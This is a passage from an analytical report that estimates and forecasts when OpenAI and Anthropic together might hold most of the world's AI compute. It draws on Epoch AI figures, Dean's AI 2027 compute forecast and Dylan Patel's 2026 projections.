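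Owners can also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes the choice facing a data centre with limited power, which can keep running old chips or use the same electricity for new ones that earn several times as much. If the gap in earnings is large enough, running the old chips no longer pays. A shortage of compute has the opposite effect, because higher rental prices keep old chips worth running. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, so a wave of early retirements looks unlikely while prices stay high.

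Shares can also change when actors retire chips at different rates. A fast-growing actor has a younger fleet than its rivals, so it retires a smaller fraction of its chips each year. Suppose an actor has 20 units of compute and the others have 80. If the others retire 10% of theirs and the actor retires none, its share rises to 22% before anyone buys new chips.

### Why the stock's growth slows towards that of additions

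The world's stock of AI compute and the amount added each year can grow at different rates for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. These rates can't both continue indefinitely, because the stock is made up of past additions.

Suppose the stock grows from 1 unit to 3 in a year, so that the year's additions are 2. If additions then grow 2.5x a year, the next year's are 5 and the stock reaches 8, a growth factor of 2.67. The year after, additions are 12.5 and the stock reaches 20.5, a factor of 2.56. If additions grow by a factor of a, each year's growth factor for the stock follows from the last one:

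next G = 1 + a × (1 − 1 / G)

The stock's growth, G, stops changing when it equals a, the growth of additions. Whatever G was at first, it moves towards a as long as additions keep growing.

Growth in the world's stock of AI compute seems to have slowed toward the growth rate of chip sales. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6x in 2023. The stock was still catching up with that surge in 2024, when it grew roughly fourfold (from summing Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates). It then tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6x in the most recent year measured. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth should slow only a little more. There are signs that sales growth is slowing further, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the evidence isn't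 statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

A lasting slowdown in chip production would take several years to fully affect the stock's growth. The table gives the stock's growth factor in the three years after a year of tripling, assuming no chips are retired.

| Growth of additions | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year | 2.67x | 2.56x | 2.52x |
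| 1.49x a year | 1.99x | 1.74x | 1.63x |
| No growth | 1.67x | 1.40x | 1.29x |

The middle row roughly shows what would happen if the world spent the same amount on AI chips every year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year since 2023, after inflation, so the compute added each year would keep growing. Chips added during the year would still make up half of the stock at the end of the first year and 39% at the end of the third.

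Shares would therefore change more slowly after a slowdown, but they would still change. The actor that starts with 10% and gets 75% of additions reaches half when the stock has grown to 2.6 times its starting size. That takes about a year if additions grow 2.5x a year, and 2.4 years if additions stop growing.

### Computing power against electrical power

Newer chips usually do more computing per watt, so an actor with newer chips than its rivals has a larger share of the world's AI compute than of its AI power. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its part of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100 equivalents with H100s and 1,210 with GB200s, or 1.76 times as many.

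If two actors had a gigawatt each, one with only H100s and the other with only GB200s, each would have half of the power, but the second would have 64% of the compute. More generally, the ratio of two actors' compute equals the ratio of their power multiplied by the ratio of their compute per watt.

In 2025, OpenAI's power capacity slightly more than tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's estimate of its compute grew about 4.5x, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e. Capacity added during the year made up 68% of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 but 78% of its estimated compute. The compute figures are less certain because Epoch AI derives them from the power figures and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded.

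Suppose the world has 10 gigawatts of chips, an actor has 1 of them, and the world adds another 10 gigawatts, half of which goes to the actor. The actor's share of the power rises from 10% to 30%. The more compute the new chips provide per watt, the larger its share of the compute will be.

| Compute per watt of new chips, compared with old | New chips as part of the world's compute | Actor's share of compute |
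|---|---|---|
| 1x (the same as counting by power) | 50% | 30% |
| 1.76x (GB200 against H100, by rated speed) | 64% | 36% |
| 4x | 80% | 42% |

Patel says that the chips going into data centres in 2026 do 3 to 5 times as much per watt as the previous generation, which would put the actor near the bottom row. That is much more than you would expect from the rated speeds of the H100 and GB200, but rated speed may miss some of the improvement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6x in a year in which compute by rated 8-bit speed grew 2.6x. Chips added that year made up 78% of the world's capacity at the end of it by the first measure and 62% by the second. An actor with newer chips than everyone else could therefore reach a majority of the capacity to run agents before it reaches a majority in H100e.

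An actor that grows faster usually has newer chips, but they aren't always more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 makes up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power. Trainium2 is about as efficient as Nvidia's Hopper chips and less efficient than the generation that followed them. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's compute by 15%.

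## Growth rates and shares measured so far

Almost all the measurements needed to calculate a crossing time come from Epoch AI, and most are estimates. The world estimates go back to 2022, while those for individual labs start at the end of 2023. The growth ratios and crossing dates in this section are this report's own calculations.

### The world total

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. It thinks the true growth rate is 90% likely to be between 2.7x and 4.1x a year, according to *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of the finding.

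*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) gives a more recent figure of 2.6x over one year. This doesn't conflict with the 3.3x a year, which covers several years and includes the surge of 2023. The difference matters a lot for projections, though, because three years of growth at 3.3x a year multiplies the world's compute by 36, while growth at 2.6x multiplies it by 18.

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, measured the 2.5x yearly growth in the compute of new chips, but this rate could rise or fall over the next few quarters. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled its quarterly shipments of them between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026,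 to 2 million H100e, which is more compute than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

The sales estimates behind these growth rates vary in quality. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 676,000 to 930,000. Its estimate for Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter is 358,000, with a wider interval of 216,000 to 535,000. Epoch AI gives no interval for Amazon's chips and warns against taking its intervals for Huawei too literally. If it always undercounted chips by the same percentage, such as 15%, its totals would be too low but the growth rates would be unaffected.

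### What five labs were using at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover five leading AI developers and attribute compute to whoever uses it. The shares in the table are the median estimates divided by total operating compute, which is 16 million H100e if chips take one quarter to install and 12 million if they take two.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
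|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38% | 51% |

No lab was close to half on its own, and all five together had a majority only if installation was slow.

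The last column is probably too high, at least for OpenAI, because a share should use the same installation delay for the lab and the world. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's power capacity to compute using the chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before, so if installation takes longer, OpenAI had fewer of the newest chips at the end of 2025 and its compute was lower too. Epoch AI says uncertainty about the delay changes the estimated compute per megawatt by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16. At 0.83, OpenAI would have had about 1.45 million H100e, or 12% of a world total of 12 million.

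The width of each interval depends mostly on what the company has disclosed. SpaceXAI's is narrow because most of its compute sat in two well-documented data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. Google DeepMind's is wide because outsiders don't know how much of Google's compute goes to DeepMind. DeepMind may therefore have had more compute than OpenAI, although OpenAI's median estimate is higher.

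OpenAI's figure has the best support. Epoch AI checked it by dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by the hourly price of renting chips. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. However, OpenAI's power figures may cover whole buildings, including cooling, rather than only computing equipment. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance, and it would lower the estimate to just over 1 million.

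Anthropic's figure starts from a less reliable source, an OpenAI memo to investors that estimated Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. But Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites built largely or wholly for Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google. A total of about a million H100e or more is therefore plausible.

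### How fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so its capacity roughly tripled each year. The figures seem to be rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so growth could have been anywhere from 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024 and from 2.8x to 3.5x in 2025.

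Growth was faster in H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, which implies growth of 3.7x in 2024. Together with the 4.5x growth in 2025, that averages about 4.1x a year.

The spending method gives a slower growth rate. Its estimate for the end of 2025 agrees with the power method's, but its estimate for the end of 2024 is higher, at 506,000 H100e compared with 384,000. By the spending method, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2x in 2025, about as fast as the world's. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions, and the 90% intervals for 2024 overlap. Both methods are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI gained much share in 2025.

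Anthropic's growth is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The 2025 estimate of 1.19 million is 5.7 times as high. Dividing the lowest 2025 figure by the highest 2024 figure gives 2.8x, and dividing the highest 2025 figure by the lowest 2024 figure gives almost 12x, although neither combination is likely. The estimates also use different methods, with the 2024 figure based on spending and the 2025 figure based on power. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025 but had about 75% as much power at the end of the year. If its compute had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had 0.73 million H100e, a 3.5x increase.

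Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales from the start of 2022 to September 2024 add up to about 5.0 million H100e, which is roughly what was running worldwide at the end of 2024 if installation took a quarter. The world's operating compute then grew 3.2x in 2025, to 16 million H100e. OpenAI's share rose from 7.7% to 10.9% and Anthropic's from 4.2% to 7.4%, taking their combined share from 12% to 18%. Their combined compute grew 4.9x, so their growth ratio against the world total was 1.54 (4.9 / 3.2).

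### Why spending growth is not compute growth

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026), the most recent evidence about the labs, found that OpenAI's spending was growing more slowly, at 3x a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The 4x is an average, and growth varied from year to year. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If those reports and the 2023 figure count the same costs, spending grew 5.8x in 2024 and 2.7x in 2025, and growth sped up again in 2026.

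A lab's spending can grow faster or slower than its compute because the price of compute changes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 for an hour of one H100e in 2024. If it was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of that year, it was paying for about 209,000 H100e ($3.58 billion divided by $1.95 and by the 8,760 hours in a year). The same calculation for the third quarter of 2026 depends heavily on the price, which is not public. Anthropic's spending would pay for 3.0 million H100e at $1.50 an hour, but only 1.5 million at $3.

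Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in chips has risen 49% a year, but chip rents rose 30% in early 2026. If rents fell as fast as chips have become cheaper to buy, spending growth of 3x would mean compute growth of 4.5x. With a 30% rise in rents, it would mean compute growth of only 2.3x.

Anthropic's $9.9 billion of third-quarter costs included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost considerably more than the same capacity under multi-year agreements, according to a company filing reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Part of the recent rise in its spending therefore comes from higher prices rather than more chips.

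If OpenAI's spending grows 3x in a year and Anthropic's 4x, and rents rise 30%, the two labs' combined compute grows about 2.6x. The world's compute grew at the same rate in the most recent year measured, so their share doesn't change. If a dollar instead buys 49% more compute, their combined compute grows 5.1x and their share nearly doubles. We can't tell from spending figures alone which case is closer to the truth.

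Spending and shares also differ in timing, because a yearly bill reflects the average fleet over twelve months, while a share refers to a single date. Chips that arrive in December add almost nothing to that year's bill. OpenAI's spending grew 2.4x between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, but by the power method its fleet grew 4.5x between the ends of those years.

### Inferring a growth ratio from two shares

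The longest published series on ownership of AI compute is Epoch AI's, which covers the five large cloud companies. Their combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The series starts in 2024 because the earlier data are thinner, and a shorter history made the combined figure unstable.

Two shares and the time between them are enough to find a growth ratio, even without knowing how fast anybody grew. The method is to run the crossing-time formula backwards:

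growth ratio against the rest = (later odds / earlier odds)^(1 / years between)

The five companies' odds rose by a factor of 1.44 over seven quarters (1.75 years), from 0.63 / 0.37 = 1.70 to 0.71 / 0.29 = 2.45. Since 1.44^(1 / 1.75) = 1.23, the annual growth factor of their compute was about 23% larger than everyone else's.

Dividing the shares instead of the odds gives the group's annual growth relative to the world total's, which is (0.71 / 0.63)^(1 / 1.75), or 1.07. This ratio is much lower than the one from the odds because the group made up most of the total. Epoch AI's sales data show the world total growing about 3.3x a year over the same period, so the five grew about 3.5x a year and everyone else about 2.85x.

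Epoch AI rounds the shares to whole percentages, and rounding alone means the ratio calculated from them could be anywhere from 1.20 to 1.26. The uncertainty in the shares themselves is larger than the rounding error.

Within the group, Google owned a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100e, and Meta owned roughly 10%, according to Epoch AI. If Google alone outgrew all other owners by a factor of 1.23 a year, it would reach half after 5.3 years. But the group's ratio doesn't show whether Google is outgrowing the others by that much, since some of the five may have grown much faster than others.

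Epoch AI also warns against reading too much into overlapping intervals. If two companies both own many Nvidia chips, an error in the figure for Nvidia's total sales moves both companies' estimates in the same direction. It may therefore be certain that the company with the higher estimate is ahead, even though the intervals overlap.

Another way to measure shares is by where the chips are. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the compute delivered since 2022, already a large majority, and China about 10%.

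### Crossing dates at the measured rates

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows 4x a year, OpenAI's average over the previous two years, and the world total grows 2.6x a year, their share grows 1.54x a year and reaches half after 2.4 years, in spring 2028. If 2.6x is instead the growth of everyone else's compute, the two companies reach half after 3.5 years, in mid-2029.

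Starting from an 11% share, OpenAI alone would reach a majority in 3.5 years (mid-2029) if its growth is compared with that of total compute, or in 4.9 years (late 2030) if it is compared with that of everyone else's compute.

Both dates for OpenAI are too early because they leave out Anthropic's growth. If Anthropic's compute also grows 4x a year and everyone else's grows 2.6x, OpenAI reaches half only after about 7.3 years. If the world total grows 2.6x a year, as the earlier date assumes, the two labs would need 34% of new chips in the first year, 52% in the second, 80% in the third, and more than the world adds in the fourth, when OpenAI is supposed to reach half. So OpenAI can have a majority by mid-2029 only if Anthropic falls behind or the labs take over chips that other companies already use.

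The table shows how changing one input at a time moves the date for the two labs together. The last two columns give years after the end of 2025.

| What changes | Labs' starting share | Labs' growth | Growth of the comparison group | Years if the group is the world total | Years if the group is everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 4x | 2.6x | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Lower starting share | 15% | 4x | 2.6x | 2.8 | 4.0 |
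| Higher starting share | 24% | 4x | 2.6x | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Faster labs | 18% | 5x | 2.6x | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Slower labs | 18% | 3x | 2.6x | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Faster world | 18% | 4x | 3.3x | 5.3 | 7.9 |

The 15% starting share is the low end of Epoch AI's range for the two labs, and the 24% share assumes only 12 million H100e were running. Uncertainty about the starting share moves the date by about a year either way. Uncertainty about growth moves it much more, and all the growth rates in the table are within the range of recent measurements. If the labs' compute grew only 3x a year, they would reach a majority in 2033 at the earliest.

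It may also be wrong to combine 4x with 2.6x, because the 4x comes from OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 and the 2.6x from the world's growth in a later year. If the labs slowed along with everyone else in 2026, the true ratio is lower than 1.54. The one comparison that uses the same year for both, 2025, also gives 1.54, but it covers only that year and uses an Anthropic figure that could be wrong by a wide margin.

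### What two or three years of data cannot show

OpenAI's three disclosed power figures give two yearly growth rates. Anthropic's two compute estimates give only one, which can't show whether its growth ratio is steady. The world's growth has also been uneven. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 before growth settled at about 70% a year.

The time OpenAI would need to reach half of the world's compute depends heavily on its share at the starting date. Epoch AI's sales estimates up to September 2023 add up to 1.0 million H100e. If that was the world's operating compute at the end of 2023, OpenAI's share was 10% then and 11% two years later. Its growth ratio against the world would be only 1.05 a year, and it would need more than 30 years to reach half. But the sales data leave out chips sold before 2022 and list none from AMD, Huawei or Amazon before 2024. If the missing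 chips doubled the total, OpenAI's share at the end of 2023 was 5%, its growth ratio was 1.48 a year, and it would reach half in about four years.

The data are also not enough to tell whether a lab with 30% or 40% of the world's operating compute can still grow faster than everyone else. On median estimates, no lab had much more than 15% at the end of 2025, so all the measured growth comes from a period when a lab could quadruple its compute without taking most of the new chips.

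An estimate for the end of 2026 will help, though its value may be limited. If the two labs' compute grew 4x in 2026 and the comparison group's grew 2.6x, the labs will have 25% to 28% of the world's compute at the end of the year. If the labs' compute grew only 3x, they will have 20% or 21%. They would reach a majority before 2030 if growth continued at the faster rate, but not until well into the 2030s at the slower one. The two shares differ by only a few percentage points, which is less than the uncertainty in the labs' starting share. The estimate will be most useful if Epoch AI uses the same method for both years, because an error in one year would then probably appear in the other and mostly cancel out.

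## Forecasts of when two companies could hold most compute

At the growth rates measured so far, OpenAI and Anthropic together could hold half of the world's AI compute as early as 2028 or not until well into the 2030s. Forecasters try to narrow this range by looking at how many chips the industry can make, how much data-centre capacity is under construction, and how much compute the labs have agreed to rent. Two published forecasts give enough detail to check, one by Romeo Dean from April 2025 and one by Dylan Patel from August 2026. A third projection comes from the two labs' own plans and contracts. The shares, growth ratios and dates for reaching half below are this report's own calculations unless a source is named.

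### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 predicted that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production. He guessed that manufacturers would double their capacity for both every year, but that newer chips would be harder to make, which would cut the growth in production by a factor of 1.2, to about 1.65x a year. He also expected chips of a given size to become 1.35x as powerful each year, which accounts for the rest of the growth.

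Dean had much less evidence for the labs' shares. He used companies' announced spending for 2025 and his own judgement after that, and he assumed for illustration that OpenAI would stay in the lead. The leader's share would grow about 1.5x a year while the world's compute grew 2.25x, so the leader's compute would grow about 3.4x a year. OpenAI would go from 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, and Anthropic from 4% to 11%, for a total of 31%. Dean didn't expect these two to pull away from everyone else. He forecast 12% for xAI, 16% for Google's AI developers and 6% for Meta's, so the five would together use about 65% of the world's compute.

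The forecast stops at the end of 2027, before the two labs reach half of the world's AI compute. The ratio of their compute to everyone else's rises from 0.099 to 0.449 over the forecast's three years, or 1.66x a year. If it kept growing at that rate, they would reach half after another 1.6 years, in the summer of 2029.

The end of 2025 is the first date at which we can compare the forecast with measurements.

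| End of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock (million H100e) | 18 | 20 sold, 16 running |
| World growth during 2025 | 2.1x | 3x |
| OpenAI (million H100e) | 1.6 | 1.74 |
| Anthropic (million H100e) | 1.0 | 1.19 |
| xAI (million H100e) | 1.5 | 0.62 |

Dean's OpenAI figure is 9% of 18 million, where 9% is the share he gives for the months around the end of 2025. The Anthropic figure is based on the assumption that the company's share rises at a steady rate from 4% to 11%. The xAI figure is the 200,000 H100e the company already had plus the 1.3 million he expected it to buy in 2025.

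Dean's forecast of the world total was close, though partly by luck, because two errors mostly cancelled out. He thought the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million (20 million divided by 3), and he then expected slower growth than occurred. He was also close on OpenAI, which had 8.7% of all chips sold, or 11% of those running. His biggest miss was xAI, which ended the year with less than half of what he expected.

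This is one year of a three-year forecast, and the remaining two are harder for OpenAI. To go from 1.6 million H100e to 20 million while the world goes from 18 million to 100 million, OpenAI would have to get 22% of all the compute added in 2026 and 2027. In 2025 it got about 12% of the compute that came into operation ((1.74 − 0.38) / (16 − 5)). The world total is also ahead of Dean's forecast. If the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 grew by the recently measured 2.6x, the world would have 52 million at the end of 2026 instead of the 40 million he expected, and OpenAI would need more chips than he thought to reach the same share.

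### Dylan Patel's forecast

Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data-centre construction and chip supply. He told Dwarkesh Patel in an August 2026 interview that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic.

*SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, 许's Chinese translation of the interview, gives the rest of the SemiAnalysis founder's numbers. OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts (GW) and Anthropic with slightly less, and each would end the year above 5 GW. The two labs would take about 30% of the capacity added worldwide in 2026 and, based on contracts already signed, 40–50% in 2027. He assumed the world would add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. When Dwarkesh Patel asked why the 2028 figure wasn't higher, he replied that even 80 GW would be extremely optimistic.

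His conclusion was that by the end of 2028 the two labs would be "controlling most of the usable flops in the world on their own", in the English wording quoted by The AI Corner, a newsletter. (Flops are arithmetic operations, so this is a claim about computing capacity, not electrical power.)

The labs' 70–80% share of additions in 2028 is an important input but less secure than the others, because it comes from the summary that 许 wrote to introduce the translation. In the exchange where Dylan Patel explains the forecast, he gives percentages only for 2026 and 2027 and says he sees nothing to stop the trend. The summary also gets some dates wrong, putting the labs' 2 GW at the start of 2024 instead of 2026 and their 40–50% of additions in 2025 instead of 2027.

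Dwarkesh Patel suggested in a question that a lab's capacity might keep tripling, from 2 GW to 6, 18 and then 54 GW at the end of 2028, while the world's capacity doubled each year. These numbers are often credited to Dylan Patel, including by The AI Corner, but they don't fit his figures. Two labs on that path would go from 36 GW to 108 GW during 2028, adding 72 GW in a year when he expects the whole world to add about 70.

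### Rebuilding the forecast year by year

Converting Patel's additions into shares of total capacity requires a figure for the world's starting capacity. A reasonable assumption is 15 GW at the end of 2025. Dean's forecast has the same figure for that date, and Epoch AI's 16 million running H100e come to about 16 GW at 977 H100e per megawatt. The labs start with a combined 4 GW, as Patel's round numbers suggest. The table uses the middle of his ranges, which is 45% of additions in 2027 and 75% in 2028.

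| End of year | World additions (GW) | Labs' part of additions | Labs' stock (GW) | World stock (GW) | Labs' share by power | Labs' share by performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | 4 | 15 | 27% | 27% |
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 13 | 45 | 29% | 29% |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 35.5 | 95 | 37% | 40% |
| 2028 | 70 | 75% | 88 | 165 | 53% | 62% |

For example, the labs get 30% of 30 GW in 2026, which is 9 GW, so they end the year with 13 of the world's 45 GW.

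The last column allows for newer chips doing more work per watt. It assumes that performance per watt triples every two years, the low end of Patel's estimate of a 3 to 5 times gain. If performance per watt instead rises 1.76x every two years, matching the gain in rated speed from the H100 to the GB200, the labs end 2028 with 58%.

So Patel's conclusion follows from his inputs. If capacity arrives evenly through the year, the two labs reach half of the world's AI compute in spring 2028 measured by performance, and in September 2028 measured by power.

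On this path, growth in the labs' power slows from 3.3x in 2026 to 2.7x in 2027 and 2.5x in 2028. They still gain share faster each year because the world's growth slows more, from 3x to 2.1x to 1.7x. The ratio of the labs' growth to the world's therefore rises from 1.08 to 1.29 to 1.43. One would expect this ratio to fall if the labs were running out of chips to buy, and its rise depends on their taking a larger share of additions each year.

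The starting figures have little effect on the result, because 150 of the 165 GW at the end of 2028 are added after the start. If the two labs started with 3.3 GW, their combined total in OpenAI's figures, instead of 4 GW, they would still end with 53% of the total. If the world started with 25 GW instead of 15 GW, they would end with 50%.

The forecast of a majority in 2028 depends far more on the labs' share of that year's additions, which is the number with the weakest source. If the labs took half of the additions in 2028, as Patel expects them to be doing by the end of 2027, they would finish the year with 43% of the world's AI compute by power, or 46% by performance. To reach half by then, they would need 67% of additions by power, or 56% by performance.

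Patel's figures for the world total have held up so far. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that the world would add more than 50 GW in 2027, about as much as the entire data-centre market had built up to the end of 2024. The forecast was a response to the investor Brad Gerstner, who had guessed about 25 GW. His guess looks too low, because the report counts more than 24 GW in advanced construction and due in 2027 at just 40 campuses, which its authors say are a small part of the sites they track.

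If Gerstner were right, the effect on the labs' share would depend on how the shortfall was divided. If the labs took 45% of a 25 GW total, they would have 35% of the world's power at the end of 2027, a little less than in the table. If they still got the full 22.5 GW and everyone else absorbed the shortfall, they would have 51%, reaching a majority a year earlier than Patel expects. A smaller buildout could therefore give the labs a majority sooner if suppliers served them first.

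Ontiveros and colleagues also think that memory and logic chips could become the main bottleneck in 2027–28. Some finished data centres might then lack enough chips to fill them, and forecasts in gigawatts would overstate the compute installed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have announced and signed

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI's example of 12 GW at the end of that year would mean growth of 2.5x a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI's plans have grown during 2026. It told investors in February that its compute would cost about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In August it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

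A campus of that size takes years to fill, so OpenAI won't have all the announced capacity soon. Its chip orders are also spread over several years. In its *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Broadcom, which helps OpenAI design its own chip, described a contract for 1.3 GW in 2027 as part of an agreement for 10 GW by 2029.

Anthropic has disclosed more because it is selling shares to the public, which US law requires it to register. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $542–567 billion on compute and infrastructure. About three quarters of this, $417 billion, is for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and the remaining $125–150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute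 goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the filing's chip contracts at about $800 billion, so the total depends a good deal on which obligations are counted.

The newsletter Measured AI projects Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028, according to *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh also says that Anthropic has committed to renting or leasing about 15 GW. The yearly projections, which are not the company's own, imply growth of 3.6x in 2026, 1.9x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028.

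The table combines them with OpenAI's plans. For OpenAI, it uses 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 (the midpoint of the 5–6 GW that outside forecasters expect) and 12 GW a year later. OpenAI has given no figure for 2028, so the table uses growth of 1.6x that year, the same as for Anthropic. The world total comes from Patel's forecast.

| End of year | Anthropic (GW) | OpenAI (GW) | Both (GW) | Growth of both | World (GW) | Share |
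|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 | – | 15 | 22% |
| 2026 | 5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 3.2x | 45 | 23% |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 12 | 21.5 | 2.0x | 95 | 23% |
| 2028 | 15 | 19 | 34 | 1.6x | 165 | 21% |

On these plans the two labs would barely gain share, growing about as fast as the world in 2026 and 2027 and slightly more slowly in 2028. They would need about 48 GW more than the table shows to hold half of 165 GW. Parekh puts the typical investment at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so building that extra capacity would cost at least $2.4 trillion.

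The table's 2028 figures are probably too low, because companies haven't yet signed contracts for all the compute they will use that year. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in March that Anthropic would take more than 3 GW of Google-designed chips in 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September the figure was 5 GW, with another 10 GW in 2028, according to a note for investors (Peterson, 2026). That is 15 GW from one supplier in two years, while Measured AI has Anthropic adding about 10 GW from all its suppliers.

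By Peterson's count, Anthropic's deals add up to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. Even if both labs had 30 GW each at the end of 2028, they would have only 60 of the world's 165 GW, or 36%.

Capacity can also arrive late. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship many more chips but wasn't sure that customers could deploy them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Memory shortages and unfinished buildings can both delay deployment. In November, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its 2027 capacity expectations after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the US elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

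Announced gigawatts don't always measure the same thing, either. Parekh describes a Louisiana campus built for Anthropic that will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute. If some of the labs' figures cover whole sites and the world total covers only computing equipment, the labs' share comes out about a third too high.

### Why the forecasts differ

Dean's and Patel's forecasts differ less than their conclusions suggest. Dean puts the two labs' share at 31% at the end of 2027, and Patel's figures give 37% by power or 40% by performance. Only Patel expects a majority, mainly because Patel's forecast covers an additional year, when the labs' share rises most.

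The larger disagreement is between Patel's forecast and the labs' contracts. Patel expects the two labs to add 20–25 GW in 2027 and about 50 GW in 2028, while the table of plans shows 11 GW and 12 GW. SemiAnalysis tracks leases and construction sites closely, so Patel may know of contracts that aren't public. But his 2028 figure is still hard to reach with what has been announced, given Broadcom's plans. Millward reports that Broadcom and its financing partners plan to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. That is only about a quarter of the roughly 75 GW that Patel expects the labs to add over 2027 and 2028. Such a small share is hard to reconcile with Peterson's forecast that Broadcom's chips will make up over 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade.

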